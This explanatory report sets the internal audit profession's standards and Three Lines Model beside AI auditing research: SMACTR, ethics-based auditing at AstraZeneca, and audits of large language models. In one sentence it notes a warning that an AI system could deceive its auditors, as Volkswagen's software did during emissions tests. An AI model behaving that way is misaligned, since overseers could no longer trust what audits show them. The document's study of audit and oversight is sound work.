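# Professional internal audit as a model for AI auditing research

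## What "internal audit" means to the profession and to AI researchers

Internal audit is a corporate profession. Its members work in a unit inside an organisation, check how well it manages its risks and controls, and report their findings to the board of directors. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a nonprofit association founded in 1941, sets the profession's international standards. It has more than 265,000 members and has awarded more than 200,000 Certified Internal Auditor certificates, according to the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026).

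Since 2020, researchers studying how to hold AI developers to account have borrowed the profession's name and some of its ideas. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues used the term "internal audit" for SMACTR, their procedure for auditing an AI product before launch. Jakob Mökander has worked on ethics-based auditing, which checks an organisation's conduct against ethical principles. Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues that the companies building the most capable models need the kind of internal audit function that corporations have. These researchers don't all use the term in the same way, but most of the confusion goes away once it is clear what the profession means by it.

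### What internal auditors do, and for whom

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define internal auditing as "an independent, objective assurance and advisory service" that evaluates and improves governance, risk management and control. Assurance is an opinion that lets someone rely on another party's claims. To form that opinion, the auditor sets the criteria, such as a law or the company's own policy, and then gathers evidence of what happens in practice. Any gap between the criteria and the facts is a finding. Advisory work, such as training staff or commenting on a draft policy, does not include such an opinion.

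The profession judges independence mainly by where the audit unit sits in the organisation. Its head, usually called the chief audit executive (CAE), answers to the board. Under the IIA's Standard 7.1, the board authorises the CAE's appointment and removal, and it must give the CAE opportunities to speak with it without senior management present. At least once a year, the CAE must confirm to the board that the function is still independent and disclose any incident that may have compromised it. The CAE often also reports administratively to an executive, preferably the chief executive.

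The same standard lists ordinary ways in which independence fails. Managers may withhold records, press auditors to change their findings, or cut the budget until the function cannot do its job. The CAE may also report to the chief financial officer and have to audit the treasury, which reports to the same officer.

Internal audit exists because boards depend on executives for information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party depends on another that knows more. The board has the legal duty to oversee risk and the power to replace senior executives. But its non-executive members work part-time, and most of what they know about the company comes from the executives they are supposed to oversee, who may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Internal audit gives the board a second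 source of information. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive (CAE) tells the board how far it can trust that report, including whether the method behind it is flawed.

### The Three Lines Model in an invented AI company

The IIA's Three Lines Model shows where this second channel fits among the other roles that deal with risk. First-line staff deliver the product and own its risks. Second-line staff provide them with expertise, monitor them and challenge them. Both lines belong to management, and internal audit is the third line.

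In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out who would fill each line at an AI developer. The example below follows that scheme. Tarn is an invented company of 200 people that sells access to a language model. One of its risks is that the model will help customers break into computer networks. Tarn's policy therefore requires staff to test, before every release, how much help the model gives, both in plain conversation and when it can run code.

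The research lead for the model is in the first line and answers to the chief scientific officer. The lead's team builds the model, runs the test and decides what to fix. The team reports expected and actual results through management to the board, usually in a risk register (a running list of known risks with a rating for each). The register lists the break-in risk for the latest release as low.

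The second line is the chief risk officer, a small risk team and the company's lawyers. They wrote the testing policy, train the researchers in it, and track figures such as incidents per quarter. The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee on whether Tarn's risk management is adequate. In this quarter's report, the officer notes that every release had a test on file.

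Tarn's CAE and one other auditor make up the third line. They had no part in building the model or writing the policy. They read the test logs, interview the researchers, and find that the team ran the test only in conversation, never with code. The risk team had checked that a test report existed but had not opened it. The policy is the criterion, the logs provide the facts, and the finding is the difference between the two. The CAE tells the board's audit committee that the "low" rating for this release is based on only half of the test the policy requires.

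The CAE has not measured how dangerous the AI model is and does not decide whether to withdraw it. Management makes that decision, with board oversight, because auditors who made it would later have to audit their own choice. The board now has a reason to distrust a number it had accepted. It could ask an outside laboratory, known in the Three Lines Model as an external assurance provider, to run the full test.

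The boundary between the second and third lines matters for AI companies because many of them have safety or ethics teams that test models. The IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". So a safety team can do excellent work, and even have a direct line to the board, without being internal audit in the profession's sense. If it helps management decide whether to release a model, it cannot also give the board an independent opinion on how well that decision was made.

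The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08, and Schuett cites two surveys that show wide adoption. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of respondents who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2021, 88% of 415 CAEs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said they had implemented it. Both surveys asked internal auditors, who have some stake in the answer, and adoption doesn't show that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit on its own is modest. In one survey of 37 CAEs at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. Critics of the model object that first-line staff have incentives to put profit first, that second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge them, and that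 several layers of checking can leave everyone assuming that somebody else is in charge.

The IIA has kept revising the model. The IIA (2020) dropped "of Defense" from the older name, Three Lines of Defense, and clarified the roles. On 8 July 2026 it replaced that paper with a new statement, one of its *Statements of Position*, which also include a companion statement on internal audit's part in enterprise risk management. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), written for the accounting firm CRI, notes that the core structure is unchanged. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), from the risk-software vendor Protecht, is more critical. It argues that the companion statement lets internal auditors take on work that second-line teams normally do, and that the recommended safeguards do not remove every worry about auditors reviewing their own work. Protecht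 sells to risk teams, so it has an interest in where the boundary falls, but the worry is fair. At Tarn, for example, the finding carried weight because the CAE had no hand in the policy.

### The IIA's own framework for auditing AI

The IIA took up AI before most accountability researchers did. In 2017 and 2018 it proposed an AI Auditing Framework in a three-part *Global Perspectives and Insights* series. The framework has three components (AI strategy, governance and "the human factor") and seven elements, including data quality, cyber resilience and ethics. The series described internal audit's role as helping an organisation understand how AI will affect its "ability to create value". This role starts from the company's interests, whereas a researcher worried about a discriminatory hiring tool starts from the people it rejects. Those people may have no bearing on the company's value,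 although the IIA's current standards do list service to the public interest among the things internal auditing enhances.

Dennis (2023), in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution Part 2*, a brief for the IIA, judged the original still largely relevant after six years, but Schuett called the original's passages on internal audit "rather short and somewhat outdated".

The IIA released an updated version of its framework in December 2023. According to the IIA (2024), it covers generative AI and large language models, draws on the Three Lines Model, and includes a checklist for auditors who are starting to examine how their organisation "approaches, uses, manages, and reports on" AI. Auditors can use the framework to assess the organisation's AI strategy or evaluate controls over data, algorithms and cybersecurity. Most of this would suit a bank that buys an AI system at least as well as a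 laboratory that trains one.

In 2026 the IIA added four questionnaires for its members, which IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) listed in August as a recent addition. The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* divide them by purpose:

- one helps audit committees judge whether the internal audit plan covers AI adequately;
- one helps risk managers assess how well management handles AI risks;
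- one helps internal auditors assess the board's oversight of AI;
- one helps internal auditors understand management's AI risks and controls.

None of this is binding, unlike the 2024 Standards, which replaced the 2017 rules and which internal audit functions had to adopt by 9 January 2025, according to the IIA's *State of the Standards Survey* page. The IIA also issues Topical Requirements, which auditors must follow when they give assurance on a particular subject. *IPPF Update* (Seeuws, 2026), a presentation by the IIA's vice president for standards and guidance, lists the topics finished or in preparation as of March 2026. They include cybersecurity, organisational resilience and fraud, but not AI. The IIA's Statements of Position, including the Three Lines Model, are not mandatory. An internal auditor who examines an AI system must therefore follow the general rules on independence,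 evidence and criteria, but the IIA has no compulsory criteria specific to AI.

### Two senses of one term

Schuett distinguishes two uses of "internal audit". In corporate governance, it means a specific function that gives the board independent assurance about the organisation's risk management, control and governance, and that sits outside senior management's control. Elsewhere, including in much of the AI literature, it means any audit that people inside the organisation carry out. An audit in this looser sense might examine a model, an application or a governance structure, and the auditors might report to the board or to a product manager whose launch date depends on the result.

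Schuett leaves Raji and colleagues out of the review of earlier work on internal audit and AI because they use the term in the looser sense. It helps to use "internal audit function" for the corporate unit and "internal algorithmic audit" for an audit of an AI system by employees of the organisation that builds it, whichever department they work in.

An audit can be internal in both senses. Schuett's 2022 article suggests that a company's third line could carry out the kind of audit Raji and colleagues describe, or commission one from outside. At Tarn, the CAE's staff could test the model themselves, which would be an internal algorithmic audit by the internal audit function. If the research lead's team ran the same test, it would still be an internal algorithmic audit, but the board would have no independent opinion.

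The line between internal and external audits is also unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, to evaluate GPT-4 and Claude models. METR does not regard itself as an auditor, though Schuett treats it as one for the sake of argument. If the distinction depends on who employs the auditor, METR's evaluations were external, since its staff worked for neither developer. But Schuett reads a 2024 paper by Abeba Birhane and colleagues as drawing the line at whether the auditor has a contract with the company, which would make the same evaluations internal.

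Both tests respond to a real threat to independence. An employee can lose their job over an unwelcome result, and a contractor can lose the next contract. The client may also control what the contractor gets to see.

The profession would classify METR's evaluation by whom it served and who controlled it. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards apply to internal auditors whether the organisation employs them or hires them from an outside firm, so an outside contractor can perform internal audit. The subject of an engagement may also be a system, so METR's work could qualify even though it examined a model rather than a company's procedures. If a developer's managers ordered the evaluation to supplement their own testing, METR was an external assurance provider. If the chief audit executive had instead hired METR to check whether those managers' tests were sound, with the results going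 to the audit committee, METR would have been doing part of the internal audit function's work, perhaps with the same staff and the same tasks.

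## The SMACTR framework: auditing an AI product before launch

SMACTR is an internal audit in the looser sense that employees examine an AI product their own company is building. Raji, Smart and colleagues introduced it in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), a paper presented at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include Google. The framework is named after its five stages, which are Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. Each stage produces documents, which together make up the audit report.

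### Why audit from the inside

When Raji and colleagues wrote their paper, journalists and academics were auditing algorithms from outside the companies that made them, usually after release. One such audit found that facial analysis systems misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. These audits made the public aware of such problems, but only after the systems had affected people.

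Outside auditors also see very little of what they audit. They can send inputs to a system and study the outputs, but companies often treat training data and earlier versions of a model as trade secrets. Employees can look at both and question the engineers. If they do so before launch, the company can still change the product or abandon it. Raji and colleagues hoped that the documents from an internal audit would give outsiders more to work with, and did not want internal audits to replace external ones.

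Later work supports the point about access. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the recommendation system of the social network X, which has published about 615,000 lines of its code. Bekavac and Mayer started from the timeline that users see and tried to trace each decision back to its source. At 13 points they could go no further because the code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. An employee could have asked a colleague for the missing pieces. Bekavac and Mayer present their method as a complement to SMACTR, which assumes that the developer cooperates.

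A company's ordinary quality checks do not fill the gap either, because they mostly test whether a system works. Raji and colleagues give the analogy of a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. They wanted a separate check on whether a product meets its maker's declared ethical principles. Many organisations had published such principles by then, and critics called them vague, but Raji and colleagues used them as audit criteria because no agreed standards existed. The audit is therefore only as demanding as the principles the company has set for itself.

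Raji and colleagues also wanted a fixed procedure. Surveys of tax compliance had found that companies are more willing to accept an audit's results when the auditors follow an established method. They describe the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and meant it to slow down developers who were used to releasing products quickly.

### Tools from finance, aerospace and medicine

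Raji and colleagues take their model of an auditor with wide access from finance, where they note that internal auditors can usually reach whatever records, people and outsourced operations they need. They cite Performance Standard 2300 from the IIA's *The Professional Practices Framework* (2007), the only IIA document among the paper's 83 references. Under this standard, auditors should identify, analyse, evaluate and record enough information to achieve the audit's objectives. The interviews in the Mapping stage also draw on how auditors in finance and healthcare do fieldwork.

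More of the working tools came from aerospace. One is the design checklist, which prompts engineers to consider questions and unusual cases they might otherwise miss. Because people can tick boxes without thinking, Raji and colleagues recommend asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk instead of asking yes-or-no questions. Another is traceability, which means linking each part of a design to the requirement behind it. This is difficult in AI, where developers may not know where a large dataset came from or what a model's internal weights mean.

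The most important method SMACTR borrows from other industries is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which is used in aerospace, medical devices, chemical engineering and other fields. A team lists the ways a design could fail, works out the effects of each failure, and ranks the failures to deal with the worst first. In one common ranking method, described in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), the team scores each failure for its severity, its likelihood, and how well existing safeguards would catch it, then combines the scores into a "risk priority number". The team can use this number to decide which risks to examine first, but it does not measure whether the product is safe. SMACTR's own chart is simpler and combines likelihood and severity into a rating of high, mid or low. As far as Raji and colleagues knew, nobody had yet used FMEA to look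 for ethical risks in AI products at this scale.

SMACTR's algorithmic design history file is based on the design history file used for medical devices. US law requires device makers to document how they checked that a product suits its intended use and how they reduced its risks. This evidence goes into the file, and the maker updates the risk assessment as new risks appear. The SMACTR version collects the documents from the whole audit so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. Intended use also matters for AI, since the same algorithm could identify cats or tumours, with very different consequences when it is wrong.

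Other parts of the framework come from more distant fields. The ethics review board is modeled on the boards that protect people in medical research, and datasheets, which describe how a dataset was collected and what it contains, are modeled on the specification sheets for electronic components.

### The five stages, with a photo booth

Raji and colleagues invented Company X, a large consultancy that builds AI systems for clients, to show how the stages fit together. The company has five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One imaginary client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse. Raji and colleagues call their procedure "validated", but they report no trial of it in a real company.

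**Scoping.** The product team gives the auditors a description of what it plans to build and confirms which principles apply. The auditors use these to write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment, which covers who the system might harm and how badly. The auditors hardly examine the system itself at this stage. An internal board with varied membership should take part in the review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. So far, the photo booth seems to risk nothing worse than inconvenience, disappointed customers and some people being unable to use it.

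**Mapping.** The auditors record who works on the product and in what role, review the existing documents, and interview the people involved. They also begin the FMEA. For the photo booth, they find that failures would mostly affect particular groups, such as autistic people, whose expressions may differ from those the system was designed to detect, and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less usual. For the screening tool, a false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Choosing to accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other is a value judgement, so the auditors should ask who made that choice and why.

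**Artifact Collection.** The auditors draw up a checklist of the documents that should exist and gather them from the product team. The datasheet and the model card are especially useful. The model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. If documents are missing, the auditors can sometimes require the team to write them, or do it themselves. The photo booth's model card includes a warning that people might misuse the system by treating a smile as proof of happiness.

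The booth's smile detector relies on CelebA, a real dataset of about 200,000 face images. Its datasheet shows that 58.1% of the faces are labelled female and 42% male, which looks fairly balanced, but 77.8% belong to people aged 45 or under. Raji and colleagues also report that 14.2% of the faces are lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, but they swapped the two labels. Their source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), gives 85.8% for lighter-skinned faces and 14.2% for darker-skinned ones. In a real audit, a team that used the swapped figures to balance the dataset could make the imbalance worse by collecting more lighter-skinned faces.

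**Testing.** After reviewing the documents, the auditors test the system, starting with the failures that the FMEA ranked highest. For the photo booth, they might create images designed to confuse the smile detector. For the screening tool, they might try a range of invented user profiles to see whether the model associates risk with race or poverty. In an ethical risk analysis chart, they combine each failure's likelihood, estimated from these tests, with its severity, estimated from the earlier stages. In the example, the smile detector works less well for some underrepresented groups, which puts the fairness principle at risk. Both products also raise privacy concerns, because the photo booth uses images of faces and the screening tool uses data about children.

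**Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and finish the risk analysis. They and the engineers then write a plan to fix the problems, and the auditors summarise the whole audit in a report. For the photo booth, the suggested changes go beyond the model:

- retrain it on more varied faces, with more from the groups that CelebA underrepresents;
- treat a smile as a good pose for a photograph, without assuming that it reveals an emotion;
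- leave the smile trigger off until the customer agrees to it on the screen;
- tell customers how the company stores their images.

With these changes made, Company X could approve the booth. The screening tool is a harder case, and the company might delay or cancel it while considering whether such a tool is ethical at all and whether its staff could carry out the fixes. The company makes these decisions after the audit with advice from the auditors, but SMACTR does not require managers to follow it.

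### Closer to the second line than the third

Raji and colleagues describe the auditors as a dedicated team of employees who should try to remain independent and objective, but do not say where the team belongs in the company. The auditors present their findings to company leaders and the product team. The framework lacks the protections on which the IIA's idea of independence mainly rests: a reporting line to the board, and rules on who appoints the head of the team, who can dismiss that person, and what happens when a manager withholds a document.

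Some of the team's tasks would also create problems for an IIA auditor. Auditors are partly checking their own work if they write a missing document and then rely on it as evidence, or if they help design a fix and later judge whether it was adequate. Helping with a fix can count as advisory work, but it weakens any later opinion from the same auditors.

Raji and colleagues' team looks more like the second line of the IIA's Three Lines Model than like internal audit, though they do not make the comparison. The team brings expertise to the engineers, tests what they have made and helps managers decide whether to launch it. Raji and colleagues also say that the goals of an internal audit are "similar to quality assurance". The team's separation from the product's developers, wide access and use of stated criteria are reasons to see it as internal audit, but a good second-line team can have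 all of these too.

At Tarn, the invented company, a SMACTR team might have spotted the missing test during the FMEA and run it. The chief audit executive instead warned the board not to rely on the "low" risk rating. A company could want both services. If its internal audit function adopted SMACTR, the function would need to send the results to the board's audit committee and leave management to supply the missing documents and make the fixes. The function would then lose some of the close cooperation with engineers that Raji and colleagues wanted.

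### What the framework leaves undecided

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that audits can become "simply acts of reputation management". Their remedy is for auditors to be mindful of their own biases and the company's, which is weak protection against a manager who wants to launch on time. They argue more convincingly that, in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audits work alongside other checks that regulators require. A company that adopts SMACTR alone gets the internal audit without those other checks.

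The framework also starts after someone has decided that an audit is necessary. It has no method for choosing which products to audit, which Raji and colleagues leave for further research. They allow for a lighter version of the process, but do not say when it would be enough. The choice matters because a company that audited only obviously dangerous products would probably have skipped the photo booth, which seemed trivial at first.

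They also don't say what result is good enough to launch the booth, such as how much better the smile detector may work for one group than another. Safety engineers usually set a level below which they will tolerate a risk, and Raji and colleagues suggest that AI ethics could develop something similar. Until it does, the auditors can report a gap but have no agreed basis for calling it acceptable. Retraining makes this harder, because changing one part of an AI model can affect its behaviour elsewhere. Improving the detector for older customers may make it worse for someone else, so the auditors would have to test it again.

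### How researchers have used SMACTR since

The most detailed adaptation is in medicine. Liu and colleagues kept the five stages but changed much of what happens in them. In scoping, auditors define what the system is for and what effect it should have on care, rather than starting from a company's own principles, because medical AI already has the common purpose of improving patients' health. Liu and colleagues also divide the work between developers, who can retrain a model, and hospitals, which usually cannot but can restrict its use, add human checks or withdraw it. A hospital that audits a product it has bought is using SMACTR outside its original setting, in which the builder audits itself. Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out the audits, and note that few clinicians have the necessary mix of skills.

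In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tried this version on their own model for detecting hip fractures, which they had developed using X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 test images, the model outperformed five radiologists, scoring 0.994 against their 0.969 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

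For the audit, they mapped how the model would fit into hospital care and carried out an FMEA. They scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency, where a 4 for severity meant the failure could injure or kill a patient. They left out the score for detection because staff would struggle to notice most of the failures. A radiologist then looked at every error the model had made. Images with abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease, appeared among the errors more often than expected. The team found six such images in the test set, and the model had got half of them wrong, compared with 2.5% of the whole set. It had also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would be unlikely to overlook.

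Six images are too few to give a reliable error rate, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that the audit was meant to find possible dangers, not to measure them. It did find one that the average score had hidden. A separate test on images from Stanford also revealed a hidden danger, as the share of fractures that the model caught fell from 95.5% to 75% at its original setting. The study is good evidence that a modified SMACTR can uncover faults before a system reaches patients. It is much weaker evidence of how SMACTR would work inside a company, because the researchers were auditing their own model and had no sales team or launch date.

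In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) adapted SMACTR and another audit framework for third-party assessors, adding set interview questions, a scoring guide and a report template. They applied the result to two working systems, a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They chose third-party assessors to avoid conflicts of interest, but they define "third-party" as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a separate audit team inside the same company could qualify.

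SMACTR's reliance on documents may suit newer systems less well. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), which proposes continuous checks on AI agents, places SMACTR among the frameworks with relatively mature auditing, but notes that these frameworks gather evidence mainly from documents. A document describes a system as it was at the time of writing, which is a bigger problem for an agent whose tools and instructions may change every week than for a smile detector.

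None of these works reports a company taking its own product through all five stages before launch, though companies may have done so without publishing anything. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that organisations carry out internal audits in different ways and rarely share the results with outsiders, so the published literature is a poor guide to how many of them use SMACTR.

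## Ethics-based auditing and the AstraZeneca case

The published work on SMACTR contains little about how an AI audit works inside a large company, where departments disagree and managers have other priorities. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, of the Oxford Internet Institute, followed the drug maker AstraZeneca for a year as it prepared for and went through an audit of how it governs AI. They and several colleagues call this kind of audit ethics-based auditing.

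### Checking conduct against principles

Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, define ethics-based auditing (EBA) as a structured process that checks an entity's present or past behaviour against relevant principles or norms. The entity may be a person, a department or a technical system, so EBA is broader than SMACTR. They focus on systems that make judgements with little or no human intervention, for example about loans, job applications or medical diagnoses. "Ethics-based" refers to the audit criteria, not to the auditors' own conduct.

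Suppose a bank publishes a code of conduct that promises fair lending. In ethics-based auditing (EBA), an auditor asks for evidence that the bank keeps this promise, such as a record of who tested the loan model for bias and what they did about the results. In certification, a third party issues a document confirming that the bank has met a set standard. An audit can lead to certification but need not, and the bank may audit itself only for its own use. EBA also differs from a legal compliance check because it concerns what an organisation should do beyond what the law requires. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander and Axente, 2021), a second paper with the same main title, describes EBA as "soft" because it is voluntary, yet "formal".

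More than 75 organisations had published AI principles by then, and some companies made ethical claims they could not support, which an audit can expose. As with SMACTR, though, the company may write its own criteria, and Mökander and colleagues concede that EBA does not guarantee a morally good outcome.

### What it takes from audit practice

EBA borrows three features from auditing in fields such as finance: a baseline set in advance, documents that let someone trace why a system went wrong, and an auditor who is independent of the people being audited. The auditor can be a government body, a contractor, an industry association or a special unit inside the company, as long as it works outside the regular chain of command. Mökander and colleagues support this point with Michael Power's book *The Audit Society* and a 2017 document from the Institute of Internal Auditors.

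That document is *Practical Applications, Part A*, the second report in the IIA's three-part series on AI. No other IIA document appears in the paper's reference list. Mökander and colleagues cite it in a sentence about preventing collusion and clarifying roles, and Mökander and Axente cite it again on collusion. Neither citation covers the profession's detailed rules on independence. This work draws only lightly on the profession's standards. Consistent with that, Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), makes the small mistake of expanding IIA as "Institute of International Auditors".

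The 2021 paper also includes a diagram of roles that resembles the IIA's Three Lines Model. The organisation is accountable to outsiders, its managers pursue its objectives and manage risk, and an independent auditor provides "objective review, assurance, and advice". Mökander and colleagues credit no source for the diagram, so the likeness may be a coincidence. Unlike the IIA's model, the diagram includes policymakers and regulators and has no second line.

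An ethics-based audit can be process-oriented, which means it examines an organisation's procedures and governance, or technology-oriented, which means it examines the system itself. In a process-oriented audit of the bank, auditors would ask whether anyone has to test the loan model for bias, and whether that person can stop its release. In a technology-oriented audit, they would read the model's code, or submit invented applications and compare the decisions. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to combine these approaches, because a bank with good procedures can still have a biased model.

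### Seven criteria and some hard constraints

Mökander and colleagues propose seven criteria for a workable audit, which place demands on different people:

- Auditors should be *holistic* and *continuous*. They look at the people and organisation around a system as well as its software, and they keep monitoring its effects after launch.
- Record-keepers should make decisions *traceable*, and the company should hold people *accountable*, with proportionate sanctions for unethical conduct.
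- Managers should be *strategic*, which means bringing policies and incentives into line with the company's values, and should let the results *drive redesign*.
- Auditors and developers should work together in a *dialectic* process, in which the auditor makes sure that the right questions get asked and answered.

Mökander and colleagues do not expect any company to meet all seven at once. The last of them also risks having auditors judge their own work, as SMACTR does. To stop auditors from being lenient with clients, Mökander and colleagues suggest that both the auditor and the system's owner should lose their licences when a system fails. But a voluntary scheme has no body to issue licences.

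Even a well-designed audit can run into conflicting principles. Suppose a bank has two groups of 100 loan applicants, and 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. If the bank lends to exactly those people, it approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Some definitions of fairness require equal approval rates. To equalise the rates, the bank must either ignore repayment altogether or treat people with the same prospects differently according to their group, and other definitions forbid this different treatment. An auditor can check that the bank chose a definition, justified it in public and applied it, but the audit does not settle the moral question of which definition the bank ought to choose.

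Agile software development causes a different problem. Agile teams work in short cycles and change their plans as customers' needs change, whereas a conventional audit compares a product with requirements fixed beforehand. The team may have replaced the audited version by the time the auditors report. Tools that record snapshots of a program during development help, but they can't show that later versions will comply.

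Auditors also need access, which companies have reasons to refuse. If the bank withholds data on applicants' ethnicity, for instance, auditors cannot tell whether the model disadvantages an ethnic group. A company may also cheat. Volkswagen installed software that changed its cars' exhaust emissions during official tests, and Mökander and colleagues warn that an AI system could deceive its auditors in a similar way.

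Mökander and colleagues doubt the objectivity of both internal audits and those by professional services firms. They favour a regulator to oversee auditors and system owners, perhaps modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. According to Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026), in *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, AI auditing still lacks established standards and accredited certifications, so companies have little basis for telling a good auditor from a poor one.

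### The audit at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca, which had more than 76,000 employees, was using AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published five principles for data and AI. They call for systems that are private and secure; explainable and transparent; fair; accountable; and human-centric and socially beneficial. Each business area could decide how to put the principles into practice. The company supported them with a compliance document, an online playbook, an advisory service for staff and a board to review high-risk uses, and it also commissioned an audit.

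Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe that audit in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. Over 12 months they sat in on weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some of them several times. The audit took place in the last quarter of 2021. AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated it, and an outside professional services firm, which the researchers agreed not to name, carried it out. It lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, roughly equivalent to three or four people working full-time. About four more full-time staff worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021.

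The auditors first reviewed the company's overall structures and processes, then looked more closely at selected AI projects. They interviewed decision-makers and read samples of documents, using AstraZeneca's own principles as the criteria. They preferred open questions to a checklist and asked, for example, what evidence would show that a system was fair. They did not inspect source code or datasets, or run technical tests on any AI system. This surprised some staff. One employee told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI", after a discussion of assumptions and paperwork.

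Mökander and Floridi call the audit external because an outside firm did the work. In the profession's terms, it could also have been an internal audit with hired staff, since the internal audit function coordinated it and the results were for company decision-makers. Mökander and Floridi do not say whether the firm or the internal audit function reported directly to the board, which would help to determine which kind of audit it was.

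### What got in the way

The first difficulty was deciding what counted as AI. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks. Some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add red tape to methods they had used for years, and one manager insisted that the team did only large-scale analytics, not AI. AstraZeneca avoided the dispute by listing examples. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis. The company then rated the systems within scope as low, medium or high risk.

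This was a sensible compromise, but it left the company without a full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to identify and choose the projects they would examine closely. That is a serious weakness, because a department could leave out its most troublesome project or not realize it counted as AI.

The second difficulty came from the company's decentralised structure. The research division built many of its own systems and had a central office to manage data, while the commercial division mostly used analytics software to support sales. Many researchers worked with patients or their data and thought of risk as harm to patients, but commercial staff thought of it in financial or contractual terms. A "high-risk" label could therefore mean different things in different parts of the company.

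Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same procedures everywhere to check compliance with rules, and adapting the more open-ended risk reviews to each business area. Drawing on the same company, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) argue in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* that checking every part of a multinational against the same rules is not always practical. They recommend harmonising risk audits instead, because local managers can explain their own choices. Both papers allow each area to describe its own risks, but they give conflicting advice on what to standardise.

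A third problem was limited access to suppliers' data. AstraZeneca's compliance document called for robust and inclusive datasets, so the auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned their training data. For systems from outside vendors, neither the company nor the auditors could fully see the data. One employee had asked a partner for access and did not get it. If a company applies its principles only to what it builds itself, managers have a reason to outsource risky projects. Mökander and Floridi suggest adding ethical criteria to purchasing rules and contracts, which would have to be done before an audit.

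The upcoming audit also changed how people behaved. Managers began to talk to their teams about the principles, and business areas set up ways to show that they followed them. This was probably useful, because AstraZeneca had spent six months writing the principles and another year spreading them through the company, and parts of it still had not heard of the compliance document when the audit took place. But several interviewees worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the main concern. One described having to remind the team that the aim was to do the right thing, not just to get through the audit.

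Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main difficulties of AI auditing are familiar from corporate governance, such as setting a scope and getting departments to agree. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply internal auditors' experience to AI. However, auditors who examine only an organisation will mostly find organisational problems, and testing the models might have revealed technical problems that were just as hard.

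The study also does not measure whether the audit made any AI system safer or fairer. Mökander and Floridi aimed only to describe the challenges, and they acknowledge that a process-oriented audit cannot verify the effects a self-learning system will have over time. They argue that companies have a financial incentive to catch problems early, citing an estimate that a software bug can cost 15 times more to fix in testing than in design. But that estimate concerns ordinary bugs, and they did not calculate what AstraZeneca saved.

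The evidence also comes from a single company, which had a stake in the research. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship through the university, and the researchers obtained their access through the same relationship. Three of the companion article's five authors worked there. The five write that they "helped guide and coordinate" the introduction of AI governance at the company, although a footnote describes Mökander and Floridi as observers. Both papers report awkward facts, so they are not simply advertisements. Still, the case is much better evidence of what such an audit involves than of whether it is worth 2,000 hours.

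### Three audits for one language model

AstraZeneca's trouble with suppliers is worse with large language models, because one company trains the model and many others build it into products. The developer cannot foresee every use, and the firms that build on the model may know little about its training. To address this, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) propose a "three-layered approach" in *Auditing large language models*, with separate audits of the developer, the model and the products built on it. The audit of the developer, called the governance audit, is process-oriented, and the other two are technology-oriented.

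| Audit | What the auditors examine | Access they need | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, division of responsibilities and risk management | Staff, facilities, internal documents and training data | Mainly the developer's managers and directors |
| Model | The model's abilities and limits before release | The model and its training data | The developer and firms that build on the model |
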